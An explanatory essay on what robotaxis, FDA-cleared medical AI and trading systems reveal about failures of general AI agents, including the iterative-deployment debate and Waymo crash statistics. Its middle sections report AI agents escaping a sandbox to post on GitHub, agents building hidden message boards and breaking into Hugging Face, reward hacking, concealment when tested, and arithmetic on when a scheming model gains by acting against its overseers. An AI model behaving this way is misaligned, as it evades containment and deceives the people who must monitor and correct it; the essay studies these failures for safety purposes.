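# What early deployments of robotaxis, medical AI and trading systems teach about failures of autonomous AI

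## Bounded deployments and the failures to look for in them

Robotaxis already carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, medical software reads scans, and trading programs buy and sell shares faster than any person could follow. These autonomous systems all work within limits on place, task, permitted actions or possible loss, which a maker or a regulator set beforehand. A *bounded deployment* is the real-world use of an autonomous system within such limits.

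General agents have much looser limits than robotaxis, medical AI and trading systems. A *general agent* is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that plans and acts with software tools across many kinds of task. The same agent may repair a program and answer a company's customers. The narrower systems may show how general agents will fail while the harm from mistakes is still tolerable. But a failure that their limits rule out will never appear in their record, however likely it is in systems without those limits.

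### How each industry sets its limits

A robotaxi is limited to its *operational design domain*, the conditions (roads, weather, speeds, hours) in which its makers designed it to drive itself. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) takes its definition from J3016, an engineering standard that also sorts driving automation into numbered levels. Robotaxis are Level 4 vehicles, which need no human intervention inside their domain, according to guidance from the AVSC, an industry safety consortium. The international standard *Road Vehicles* treats the domain of a Level 5 vehicle as unlimited. Such a vehicle could drive anywhere, roughly as a general agent could take on any kind of office work.

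The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) makes the domain a condition of the permit. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a manufacturer to name the domain, list its restrictions, including any geofence (a boundary drawn on the map), and certify that its cars cannot drive themselves outside it. The manufacturer must also explain what a car will do if it ends up outside the domain, which can happen when fog forms around it, for example. Emergency officials can declare an area off limits during an incident, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet out of the area. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) adds that the department may restrict the size of a company's fleet and where, how fast or in what weather it drives. Before deployment,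 an ordinary robotaxi must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one.

A medical device is limited by a statement of its *intended use*, the purpose for which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed it on the market. Most AI devices give a result to a clinician, who decides what to do, though a few return a diagnosis without a specialist reading the image. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) counts about 1,450 authorized devices, most of them in the middle of three risk classes. Makers generally had to show that their device was substantially equivalent, in intended use, technology and test results, to one already on the market. To change the software later, a maker must usually file again, unless the change fits a plan that the FDA has already reviewed.

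This limit is weaker than a geofence in that it restricts what the maker may sell the device for but does not stop the software from running on kinds of patients it was never tested on. It also suits chatbots poorly, because a chatbot will answer whatever a patient types. As of June 2026, the FDA had apparently authorized no generative devices, and it has since sought public comment on how to regulate generative and agentic ones (FDA, 2026).

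Trading firms limit the possible loss. A trading program chooses and sends its own orders, while people set the strategy and watch the results. The market access rule of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires brokers to check those orders before they reach an exchange. According to the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), the checks must block orders that would exceed a pre-set credit or capital limit, look like duplicates, or have an implausible price or size. One reason the agency's staff give is that an automated error can compound rapidly and spread from one firm across the whole market.

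FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the brokerage industry's own regulator, describes hard blocks, which stop an order, and soft blocks, which an employee may lift after a review. It also lists mistakes firms make with these controls, such as choosing thresholds that make no sense for their business, exempting certain types of order, and running several separate controls without adding up the exposure across them.

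*Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a guide for investors, describes the limits that exchanges themselves impose. If the S&P 500 index falls 7 or 13 percent below the previous day's close, all trading stops for 15 minutes, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later. If the index falls 20 percent, trading stops for the rest of the day. Each stock may trade only within a band around its average price over the preceding five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes.

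None of these limits constrains what the system optimises. A cap on order size, for example, still allows a trading program to pursue a badly chosen objective through small orders.

### Six classes of failure

Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. An *alignment-relevant failure* lies in what the system pursues, or in whether people can correct it. Many failures of autonomous systems are of other kinds. Engineers can replace a cracked camera, or give more training to a car that lacks the skill to park on a steep hill, without examining the system's goals.

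*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) makes a similar distinction using a model from economics, in which a principal delegates work to an agent. In this model, misalignment arises when someone has mis-specified the agent's objective, or when one side has information that the other lacks. The second condition is a useful guide to where to look for failures, because people cannot correct an error that they cannot see. Taken literally, though, it covers nearly every machine, since a car's sensors always register things that its passengers do not.

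A failure may also have causes outside the machine. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) matches three standard problems from the safety literature with real cases, including two fatal crashes. It found that investigators of both crashes put the main blame on how people and companies had used the safety features, rather than on the features themselves. A classification that covered only the software would miss such causes.

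Six classes take in both sides. The examples that follow are invented.

An *objective failure* is harm caused by a conflict between a system's goals, or by the system pursuing a measure instead of the purpose behind it. Suppose a supermarket lets a program order its milk and scores the program only on how rarely the shelf is empty. The program soon orders more milk than the shop can sell, and the surplus goes sour. Engineers often call this reward hacking. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) think that name is unfair, because the program has correctly optimised a flawed score.

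An *unfamiliar-situation failure* is wrong behaviour in conditions that were missing from the system's training and testing, or rare in them. For example, a robot mower tested only on bare summer lawns might shred a garden hose hidden under autumn leaves. This class of failure is the closest to a plain lack of skill, and some cases are nothing more than that. The system's response to conditions it can't handle is what matters for alignment. A mower that was just as bad at spotting hoses, but stopped and alerted its owner, would not have damaged the hose.

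An *override failure* occurs when the system does not yield to a person or rule entitled to stop or redirect it. For instance, a lift keeps answering calls after a firefighter has turned the key that should take it out of service. An *oversight failure* occurs when the person or process meant to catch the system's error misses it, catches it too late or makes it worse. For instance, a bank clerk who has approved four hundred good payments prepared by software signs a fraudulent one without reading it. The two failures can be told apart by whether anyone ordered the system to stop in time.

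An *interaction failure* is harm caused by several automated systems acting on one another or failing together. For example, suppose one thermostat in an open-plan office turns on the boiler whenever the room is below 21 degrees, and another turns on the air conditioner whenever it is above 20. The boiler and the air conditioner can then run at the same time all night, even though each thermostat is doing what its owner set it to do.

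*Concealment* means that the system hides what it did or behaves differently when it detects a test. For example, a cleaning robot might scrub every room when the supervisor's badge is in the building, but on other days log the rooms as clean without scrubbing them. The definition doesn't require an intent to deceive, so it can apply to quite simple software.

One event can belong to several classes. If the supermarket's manager never opened the storeroom, the sour milk is an oversight failure as well.

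### Whether driving is an alignment problem

Some people argue that driving needs no alignment because a car has clear aims: reach the address, obey traffic law and hit nothing. If that were true, robotaxi failures would teach little about general agents beyond ordinary engineering. The most rigorous version of this view comes from the driving-technology company Mobileye. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposes mathematical rules for safe driving, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which cover such things as the gap a car must keep behind the one in front. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) explains that the rules break safety down into conditions engineers can check, so that a car that complies will provably avoid collisions.

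Their opponents reply that "do not hit things" requires a good deal of judgement. A car must avoid not only things in its lane but things about to enter it, so it has to forecast what a cyclist or a dog will do next. Much of that is skill, but no forecast is certain, and somebody has to choose how sure the car must be that a grey shape is a plastic bag before it drives on. A car that brakes for every bag will get hit from behind, and one that brakes too seldom may someday hit a child. Even with better sensors, which reduce the doubt, somebody must still decide how to weigh one error against the other. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, made the related complaint that these systems make estimates but cannot assess whether an estimate is good enough to act on.

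The formal rules contain such judgements too. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that the line they draw between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts. They also guarantee zero accidents only if every car follows them, which human drivers will not do. Traffic law is not a complete specification either. California requires a robotaxi's maker to certify that the car will obey the vehicle code, except where breaking it is necessary for somebody's safety. The code leaves the car's designers to work out when that is the case.

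Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers to check how well researchers had written down such trade-offs. The papers covered driving software trained by reinforcement learning, in which software finds by trial and error the behaviour that earns the most numerical reward. For nine of the papers, they could calculate the reward for an imaginary car that crashes halfway through its trip and for one that never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash the higher reward.

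It is easy to see how this happens. Give a car one point per kilometre on a ten-kilometre trip and deduct three for a crash. A crash at the halfway mark earns 5 − 3 = 2 points, and staying parked earns 0. A larger penalty fixes the order but may still tolerate far too much risk. To measure that tolerance, Knox and colleagues looked for the probability of arriving safely, *p*, at which driving and staying parked are equally good:

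*G*(parked) = *p* × *G*(arrival) + (1 − *p*) × *G*(crash)

Here *G* is the total reward for a trip. If the penalty in the example is raised to 100 points, *G* is 0 for parking, 10 for arriving and −95 for crashing. Then *p* is about 0.905, so a car that crashes every 100 kilometres scores as well as one that stays parked. None of the nine published functions required safer driving than the estimated record of a drunk American aged 16 or 17. Under the strictest, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as that driver and still score at least as well as a parked car.

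These functions come from research papers, one of them about a racing video game, and are not evidence of what commercial robotaxis use. Making the crash penalty larger would mostly fix it, but larger numbers do not help with the other things on Knox and colleagues' list, such as passengers' comfort, delay, pollution and the interests of people outside the car, where those affected disagree about the weights. All eight research teams that described their method had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) later found no comprehensive framework for validating such functions, only a manual set of eight checks.

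Driving poses an alignment problem, but a small one. Nearly everyone agrees on which outcomes are worst, and traffic law settles many of the remaining conflicts. An agent that handles a company's correspondence has much less agreement and law to guide it. A 2020 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *New article from Oren Etzioni*, pointed out that working self-driving cars and AI doctors would mean that people had solved limited versions of AI safety, and that whether those solutions scale up is a separate debate.

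### The three industries beside general agents

Working conditions differ as much as goals do. For general agents, some of the most detailed figures come from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It sampled nearly a million tool calls, which are single actions such as running code or sending a message. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 percent of them. Only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions. Claude classified the calls, and the data cover only Anthropic's customers in late 2025 and early 2026.

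New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20 percent of sessions. The most experienced users did so in more than 40 percent, but they also interrupted it more often, which suggests that they were still watching.

| | What the system can do | Speed | Can people undo it? | Who watches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis | Steer, accelerate, brake and stop within the domain | Fractions of a second | A wrong turn, yes; an injury, no | Remote staff, over a link that the California DMV requires |
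| Medical devices | Return a result for one cleared use | Usually seconds or minutes, though harm may take years to show | Often, if a clinician catches the error before treatment | Usually a clinician; later the maker and the FDA, through reports of harm |
| Trading programs | Send and cancel orders within credit and capital limits | Often thousandths of a second or less | Seldom, once a trade has gone through | Automatic checks before the trade, surveillance staff after it |
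| General agents | Run code, call outside services, send messages | Median stretch of work about 45 seconds, the longest over 45 minutes, in Anthropic's data | Usually; 0.8 percent of actions appeared irreversible | The user or another person, for about 73 percent of actions |

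## The case for learning from early deployment, and the case against

Engineers usually make a technology safe by using it, seeing what goes wrong and fixing that. Robotaxis, medical software and trading programs all developed this way. AI safety researchers have long disagreed about whether general agents can too. If they can't, even a perfect record of what went wrong in the three industries would be of limited use, because the failures that matter most in general agents would not show up in time.

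### Releasing systems in order to learn from them

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, follows a policy of trial and error that it calls *iterative deployment*. It releases gradually more powerful systems, watches what happens and uses the findings to make the next system safer. *How we think about safety and alignment*, which OpenAI published in early 2025, explains why. The company once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at every cognitive task, to arrive in a sudden jump. The only way to practise for such a jump was to treat weak systems as if they were dangerous, as OpenAI did when it at first held back its language model GPT-2. It now expects a series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last, which would let people learn about the next system's problems by studying the current one.

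Learning from early deployment works only to the extent that successive systems are alike. OpenAI concedes that lessons from earlier models and other training methods are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, who used to lead the company's policy research, objected that the document pushes OpenAI towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

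OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example of this policy. The company let some of its staff use a model that could work alone for very long periods, and the model did things that tests before deployment had not revealed. In one case, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to an internal chat, but the task's instructions said to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing website. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its *sandbox*, the isolated computer meant to keep it off the internet, and posted the results on GitHub.

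OpenAI paused access, turned such incidents into new tests and retrained the model. It also added a monitor that reviews a whole session, because a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to something nobody would have approved. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored staff access to the model.

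Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes a similar loop that runs mostly before release. Developers train a model, audit it with several independent methods, look for the cause of anything alarming, rewind the training and try again. The essay assumes that nobody will soon have a theory good enough to predict whether a given attempt at alignment will work, but that developers can catch most failures. In its early example, Claude 3.7, tests of partly trained versions found reward hacking on programming tasks, and Anthropic partially corrected it by adjusting the training.

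People who favour learning from early deployment often compare it to air accident investigation. When an airliner crashes, investigators reconstruct what happened and publish the causes so that other airlines and manufacturers can act on them. On this view, an accident is useful mainly because it gives engineers a detailed, real failure that they can try to reproduce and then prevent, rather than because it frightens politicians into action.

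Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect society to get this kind of evidence whether or not AI companies plan for it. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI methods may improve suddenly, but that people adopt them slowly, one sector at a time, wherever mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, because losing a game harms no one. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated rounds of driving and collecting data, but this took over two decades because safety limited how much each round could expand on the last.

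If adoption always works like this, a dangerous system has to do many minor jobs before anyone gives it an important one. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They conclude that a system with so little common sense would fail its early tests.

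Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence from the robotaxi industry is that safer companies did better, and they think safety was much of the reason. Waymo, which they describe as cautious, leads the market, while Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit had poor safety records and dropped out. But four companies (the fourth is Tesla) is a small sample, and Waymo also had an unusually rich parent company.

Narayanan and Kapoor's medical example is a tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate when the company validated it, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which is no help when nobody has spotted the sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor take the episode as a reason why adoption is slow, but the system also passed early tests that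 it should have failed.

Slow adoption does not protect people from AI systems that cause harm before they are adopted. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts the essay's picture, in which real-world use shapes each advance, with a scenario in which a company develops extremely capable AI in relative isolation. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI models, mainly one that the company had never released, broke out of a security test and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other people. Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the immediate consequences were limited, but the break-in did not depend on any hospital or bank adopting the unreleased model. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that they also recommend defences outside the model, such as better security at likely targets, and that these work wherever an attack comes from.

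### Problems that training hides

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, alignment researcher John Wentworth (2022) accepts that trial and error works in most fields. He argues that if it also works for alignment, humanity probably survives without much special effort, because companies fix the faults their customers complain about. He concludes that anyone who wants to improve the odds should study the cases where it fails. These include a sudden jump in AI ability and deliberate deception by the AI, but he gives most of his attention to more ordinary cases.

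He asks the reader to imagine a software executive who pays developers each time they reduce the number of error messages on the manager's dashboard. The developers soon learn to make the program fail silently. Customers have the same problems as before, but nobody at the company can see them.

Wentworth thinks that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has the same flaw. People judge a model's behaviour, and training makes the behaviour they approve of more common, along with any faults they overlook that help to earn approval. In one experiment, a robot hand learned to hover in front of a ball so that it appeared to the human judge to be grasping it. This requires no cunning and can happen in quite weak systems. Wentworth expects RLHF to fix some problems in the short term and make the rest harder to see, so a later disaster is more likely to come without warning.

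A commenter on the essay objected that this treats trial and error as either working or failing, when RLHF fixes some problems and hides others, and the open question is whether it fixes enough. Wentworth replied that companies will make the easy fixes anyway, and that he puts the probability that trial and error fails for AGI close to 1. He based that figure mainly on an argument by Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, that trial and error can improve only what people can easily measure. The commenter pointed out that Christiano is far less pessimistic about the consequences of that limit.

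In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, Max Harms defends a position between these two. He imagines a very careful project with an AI at about human level that already accepts correction most of the time, and guesses how likely each of Wentworth's problems is to ruin the project: 25 percent for a sudden jump in ability, 50 percent for deception or hidden faults, and 70 percent for confusion about what the project should be aiming at. If the three are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11 percent. Harms presents these numbers as thinking aloud. He also expects the method to fail, but he disputes Wentworth's certainty.

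Harms also asks whether the pessimistic argument proves too much, since other fields have equally stubborn problems and still make progress. Wentworth answered that they make progress when enough customers can recognise a fault, and that fields without this check mostly stagnate or fake progress. If he is right, robotaxis are an unusually favourable case, because everyone can see that a car has hit something. A patient whose scan the software misread may never find out, and someone who asks a general agent for legal research often can't tell whether it is any good. Narayanan and Kapoor draw a similar contrast between transport, where people can usually trace a harm to a product, and social media, where researchers still dispute what harm the products do. A good robotaxi record is therefore weak evidence that trial and error will work for tasks whose results people can't judge.

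Anthropic admits that its own plan has a version of the same problem. Each round of testing and retraining favours models that pass the tests, whether or not they are aligned. With half a dozen or more excellent and varied tests, developers might repeat the loop thousands of times before this mattered, but with two or three tests and some bad luck, a handful of rounds could produce a dangerous model that passes. Anthropic also expects the plan to weaken once models reason much better than people do.

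### The attempt that nobody can repeat

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, has long argued that the first system able to overpower humanity must be safe on the first try, because a failure would leave nobody alive to make a second attempt. Engineers can usually lose a few prototypes and try again, but here they couldn't, however much they had learned from weaker systems.

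A *warning shot* is an early, survivable failure that reveals a danger before it can do far greater harm. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that any disaster people survive will almost certainly come from a much weaker AI, which makes it easy to draw the wrong lesson. For example, if a terrorist tricked a chatbot into helping to make a biological weapon, AI companies could answer that the chatbot was too stupid to spot the trick and that the remedy is a smarter one.

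Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that people respond well to shocks. Scientists still dispute whether a laboratory accident started the COVID pandemic, but the possibility alone seemed a good reason to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Yet as of August 2025, such research was continuing largely unchecked around the world. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the reaction to earlier signs of trouble in AI as a collective shrug.

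The break-in at Hugging Face tested that prediction, with mixed results. A week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, its chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington to push for the speedy release of its latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). A month later, OpenAI was still pausing some of its work and had delayed its next model, as Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI did more than shrug off the break-in, but the decision was its own and left its competitors free to carry on.

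Yudkowsky and Soares also reject the comparison with aviation. They contrast AI with the Apollo 1 spacecraft, in which a fire killed three astronauts during a launch rehearsal in 1967. NASA's engineers understood every component, and they traced the fire to a probable cause, a wire with worn insulation near a leaky cooling pipe in a cabin full of pure oxygen. Six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the Moon succeeded. AI developers don't assemble a model from parts they understand. When it misbehaves, they retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, usually without learning what inside the model produced it.

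This difference is real, but air crash investigators also find causes in crew training, maintenance schedules and warnings that never reached the right person. An AI company can investigate all of these without understanding its model's internal workings.

Gradual progress, on which OpenAI's policy relies, also doesn't guarantee early warning. An AI might learn to deceive people, and to judge whether an attempt to take control would succeed, before it is powerful enough to succeed. If it had goals that people would oppose, it would then have every reason to behave well until it was likely to win. The usual comparison is with sailors planning a mutiny, who keep quiet until enough of them have joined. The captain sees an orderly ship until they act, even if no sailor has suddenly become more capable.

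Critics reply that the comparison covers only attempts to take control. A system that would never risk an open revolt might still cheat on a task or hide a mistake, because the stakes are lower and it often gets away with it. Some people on both sides of this debate accept that humanity may never see a failed takeover, but expect many smaller problems. They disagree about how much caution these would prompt.

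In his reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano accepts that people must succeed at the first critical attempt, if there is a single one. But he argues that they can learn before then by studying weaker models, building small versions of the feared failures and checking whether their tools detect them. He thinks the difficulty lies more with institutions than with the science. A company can't sell a bridge that keeps falling down, but it can build and sell AGI without having solved alignment, and nothing forces it to wait. He also doesn't promise that there is enough time. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that by September 2026 Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

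An argument from 2026 holds that the patient, scheming AI has become less plausible, because companies retrain and replace their models so often. A model that expects to lose its present goals next month gains little by waiting. Some simple arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds now, *q* the chance that it succeeds later, and *r* the chance that retraining changes the model's goals in the meantime. If failing and being retrained are equally bad by the model's present goals, it does better to act now whenever

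*p* > (1 − *r*) × *q*

Suppose *q* is 90 percent. If nobody ever retrains the model, *r* is 0, and the model should wait until its chance of success is above 90 percent. People would then see very few failed attempts. If *r* is 95 percent, the threshold drops to 4.5 percent. A model might then act on a one-in-twenty chance of success, and nearly all such attempts would fail where people could see them. Uneven abilities could also lead to visible failures, because a model that is brilliant at programming but poor at judging people may overestimate its chances.

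The argument is weakest in what it assumes about *r*, because a model that expects its successor to share its goals, or thinks it can arrange this, has a reason to wait. The argument also gives reason to expect more failed attempts, but it doesn't show that anyone will understand them.

### Five conditions

Each of these objections describes a way for trial and error to break down. Turned around, they give five conditions that must all hold if an early failure is to teach people in time:

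1. The failure already occurs in the weaker system.
2. Somebody notices it.
3. It is survivable.
4. Investigators diagnose it correctly.
5. The repair carries over to the stronger system.

Because all five conditions must hold, the chance of learning can be low even when none of them looks doubtful. If each held 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold only about a third of the time. In practice they are not independent. For example, a system that hides its failures makes them harder both to notice and to diagnose.

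Some failures don't occur in weaker systems, as OpenAI's long-running model shows. Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, and those that tried the same task gave up on posting to GitHub. People could have watched them for years without learning that a more persistent successor would look for a way out. Limits on a deployment can hide failures in the same way.

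Leaded petrol is Wentworth's example of a failure that nobody notices in time. It made engines run more smoothly, and a laboratory test would have found nothing wrong. The lead also made people less intelligent and more aggressive, but this became clear only after decades of use on a huge scale. Testing AI is harder still because some models behave differently when they detect a test. A record without serious incidents is also weak evidence of safety where most of the expected harm comes from rare, very large events.

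Wentworth imagines an unsurvivable failure in which an AI designs a fusion generator so cheap that people can build one in a garage. The design works, and the plans spread online before anyone discovers that the generator is easy to turn into a bomb. Everyone would notice the first explosion and understand its cause, but no one could withdraw the plans. Geofences and trading halts exist to keep failures smaller than this. Loosening such limits would reveal more kinds of failure but make each one harder to survive.

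The Hugging Face break-in shows how a wrong diagnosis can cause a company to miss a warning. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May an OpenAI team saw agents using a software server as a message board and reaching the internet without permission. When the server broke down in early July, the leaders who handled the problem did not know that the agents were communicating, or why it mattered. They treated it as a security fault, closed the hole they knew about and restarted the tests. Outsiders had even less information. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) complained that the company's first announcements had made the episode sound much milder than it was.

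People drew different lessons from the break-in even though the facts were public. OpenAI called it a warning shot about agents that can work around technical controls. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argued that the real lesson was how self-serving hype leads regulators to the wrong fixes. A regulator who accepted OpenAI's account would probably demand stronger containment of models, while one who accepted Klonick's would first distrust the company's description of the problem.

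In the same episode, rebuilding the server wiped the message board, but within days the agents had found another way onto the internet and built a new board out of folder names. OpenAI also had monitors that read the reasoning of most of the programming agents its staff used, but it had not switched them on for these tests. It later concluded that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

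## What fleet crash statistics can and cannot show

Robotaxis leave a better statistical record than medical software or trading programs. Companies must report robotaxi crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, and Waymo also publishes how far its cars drive with nobody at the wheel. Researchers can divide Waymo's crashes by that distance and compare the resulting rate with human drivers' crash rate.

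### Waymo's cars and human drivers

Waymo's own researchers wrote the main peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). It covers 56.7 million driverless miles through January 2025. The Waymo crash data come from the company's reports to NHTSA. The human benchmark comes from police crash records and state mileage figures, matched to the same places and types of road and vehicle.

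Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that injured someone, set off an airbag or caused a suspected serious injury. The largest reduction was at intersections, where injury crashes between vehicles were 96 percent less common. The data are reasonably compatible with a reduction of 87 to 99 percent (the 95 percent confidence interval). Kusano and colleagues sorted the crashes into eleven types and found none in which Waymo did significantly worse than people.

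By the end of June 2026, Waymo's fleet had driven 271.3 million miles, and the company was still reporting similar results. The crash counts below are calculated from Waymo's percentages.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference | Waymo's crashes | Crashes expected of human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | about 183 | about 1,024 |
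| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | about 80 | about 437 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | 3 | about 58 |

Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are now rear-end collisions. Their rate is only 48 percent below the benchmark, probably because a robotaxi has little control over the driver behind it.

### Choosing the human benchmark

The human crash rate is harder to measure than Waymo's. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That makes one crash in 200 miles, but each driver crashed after 100. A robotaxi company counts crashes per mile driven by its own cars, so the fair human comparison is the number of vehicles in crashes per mile. In 2022, the United States had 3.3 vehicles in crashes per million miles, but 1.9 crashes per million miles. Using the lower figure would make a robotaxi look over 1.7 times as dangerous, relative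 to human drivers, as it is.

People also fail to report about 32 percent of injury crashes to the police, while robotaxi companies report nearly everything. Waymo therefore raises its benchmark for the human injury rate to account for the unreported crashes. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 instead of 3.77, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82 to about 74 percent.

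Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, avoided the correction by reading the crash reports. In *Rise of the machines* (2026), they judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each of 736 crashes involving Waymo and its competitors. They answered yes or maybe for 22 percent. Of these, 64 happened in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers in the same areas. The injury crash rate was 81 percent lower. The method is subjective, but the researchers counted every "maybe" as a yes, which raised the robotaxis' crash rate.

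The two analyses agree about Waymo but differ widely about human drivers. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of that gap. Most of the rest probably arises because Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area, while Waymo gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars spend most of their time. Waymo's choice is sensible, since a taxi in the city centre should be compared with other traffic there. But it means that Waymo's figure of 90 percent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, compared with 76 percent from Teoh and colleagues' figures, depends heavily on a model of where people crash.

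The statistics also cover a limited range of driving. Neither analysis includes freeways, and Waymo's main cities get hardly any snow. In Teoh and colleagues' data, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. About half of the Waymos that crashed had nobody inside to injure. Waymo replies that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes that set off airbags have fallen just as far as injury crashes.

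The average human crash rate includes crashes by drivers who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone. That average is the right benchmark for judging whether robotaxis reduce injuries today, but a passenger may want to know how a Waymo compares with a sober professional. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared robotaxis in San Francisco with human ride-hail drivers and found that automated cars with a safety driver on board crashed about as often as the ride-hail drivers. Its data covered only about a million driverless Waymo miles. Waymo points out that nobody publishes enough data on taxi and ride-hail drivers to make this comparison for every kind of injury.

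None of these results extends to other companies. Outsiders can't calculate those companies' crash rates because the law requires them to report crashes but not miles driven, a gap that IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) criticizes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types (ADS stands for automated driving system). It covers every company that files reports, but its method can't distinguish between two fleets with the same mix of crashes, even if one crashes ten times as often.

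Even Waymo's total combines many versions of its software, because each version alone would have too few crashes to analyse. The pooled rate is good evidence of how safe the fleet has been, but weaker evidence of how safe the latest update is.

### How many miles it takes to learn about deaths

Road deaths are so rare that even 271 million miles of driving reveal little about a fleet's death rate. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013.

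Let *f* be the chance of a fatal failure in any one mile. If the miles are independent of each other, the chance of driving *n* miles without a fatal failure is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. A fleet with a clean record can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any value of *f* that would have given it less than a 5 percent chance of that record. The highest value it can't rule out satisfies

(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *f*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When *f* is tiny, ln(1 − *f*) is very nearly −*f*, so

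*f* ≈ 3 / *n*

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If *f* is 1.09 per 100 million miles, *n* is 275 million miles, the figure Kalra and Paddock give. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

A record of zero crashes can be weak evidence when the mileage is low. Waymo lists a 100 percent reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, where its cars had driven 8.6 million miles without one. Human drivers would have had about two over that distance. By the rule of three, Waymo's true rate could be as high as 0.35 per million miles, which is higher than the human rate of 0.22.

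Waymo's whole fleet has now driven almost 275 million miles, but not without a death, and each death loosens the bound. Suppose a fleet has two fatal crashes in 200 million miles. The Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare and independent events, gives the chance of seeing two or fewer when the expected number is *m*. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives

e⁻ᵐ × (1 + *m* + *m*²/2) = 0.05

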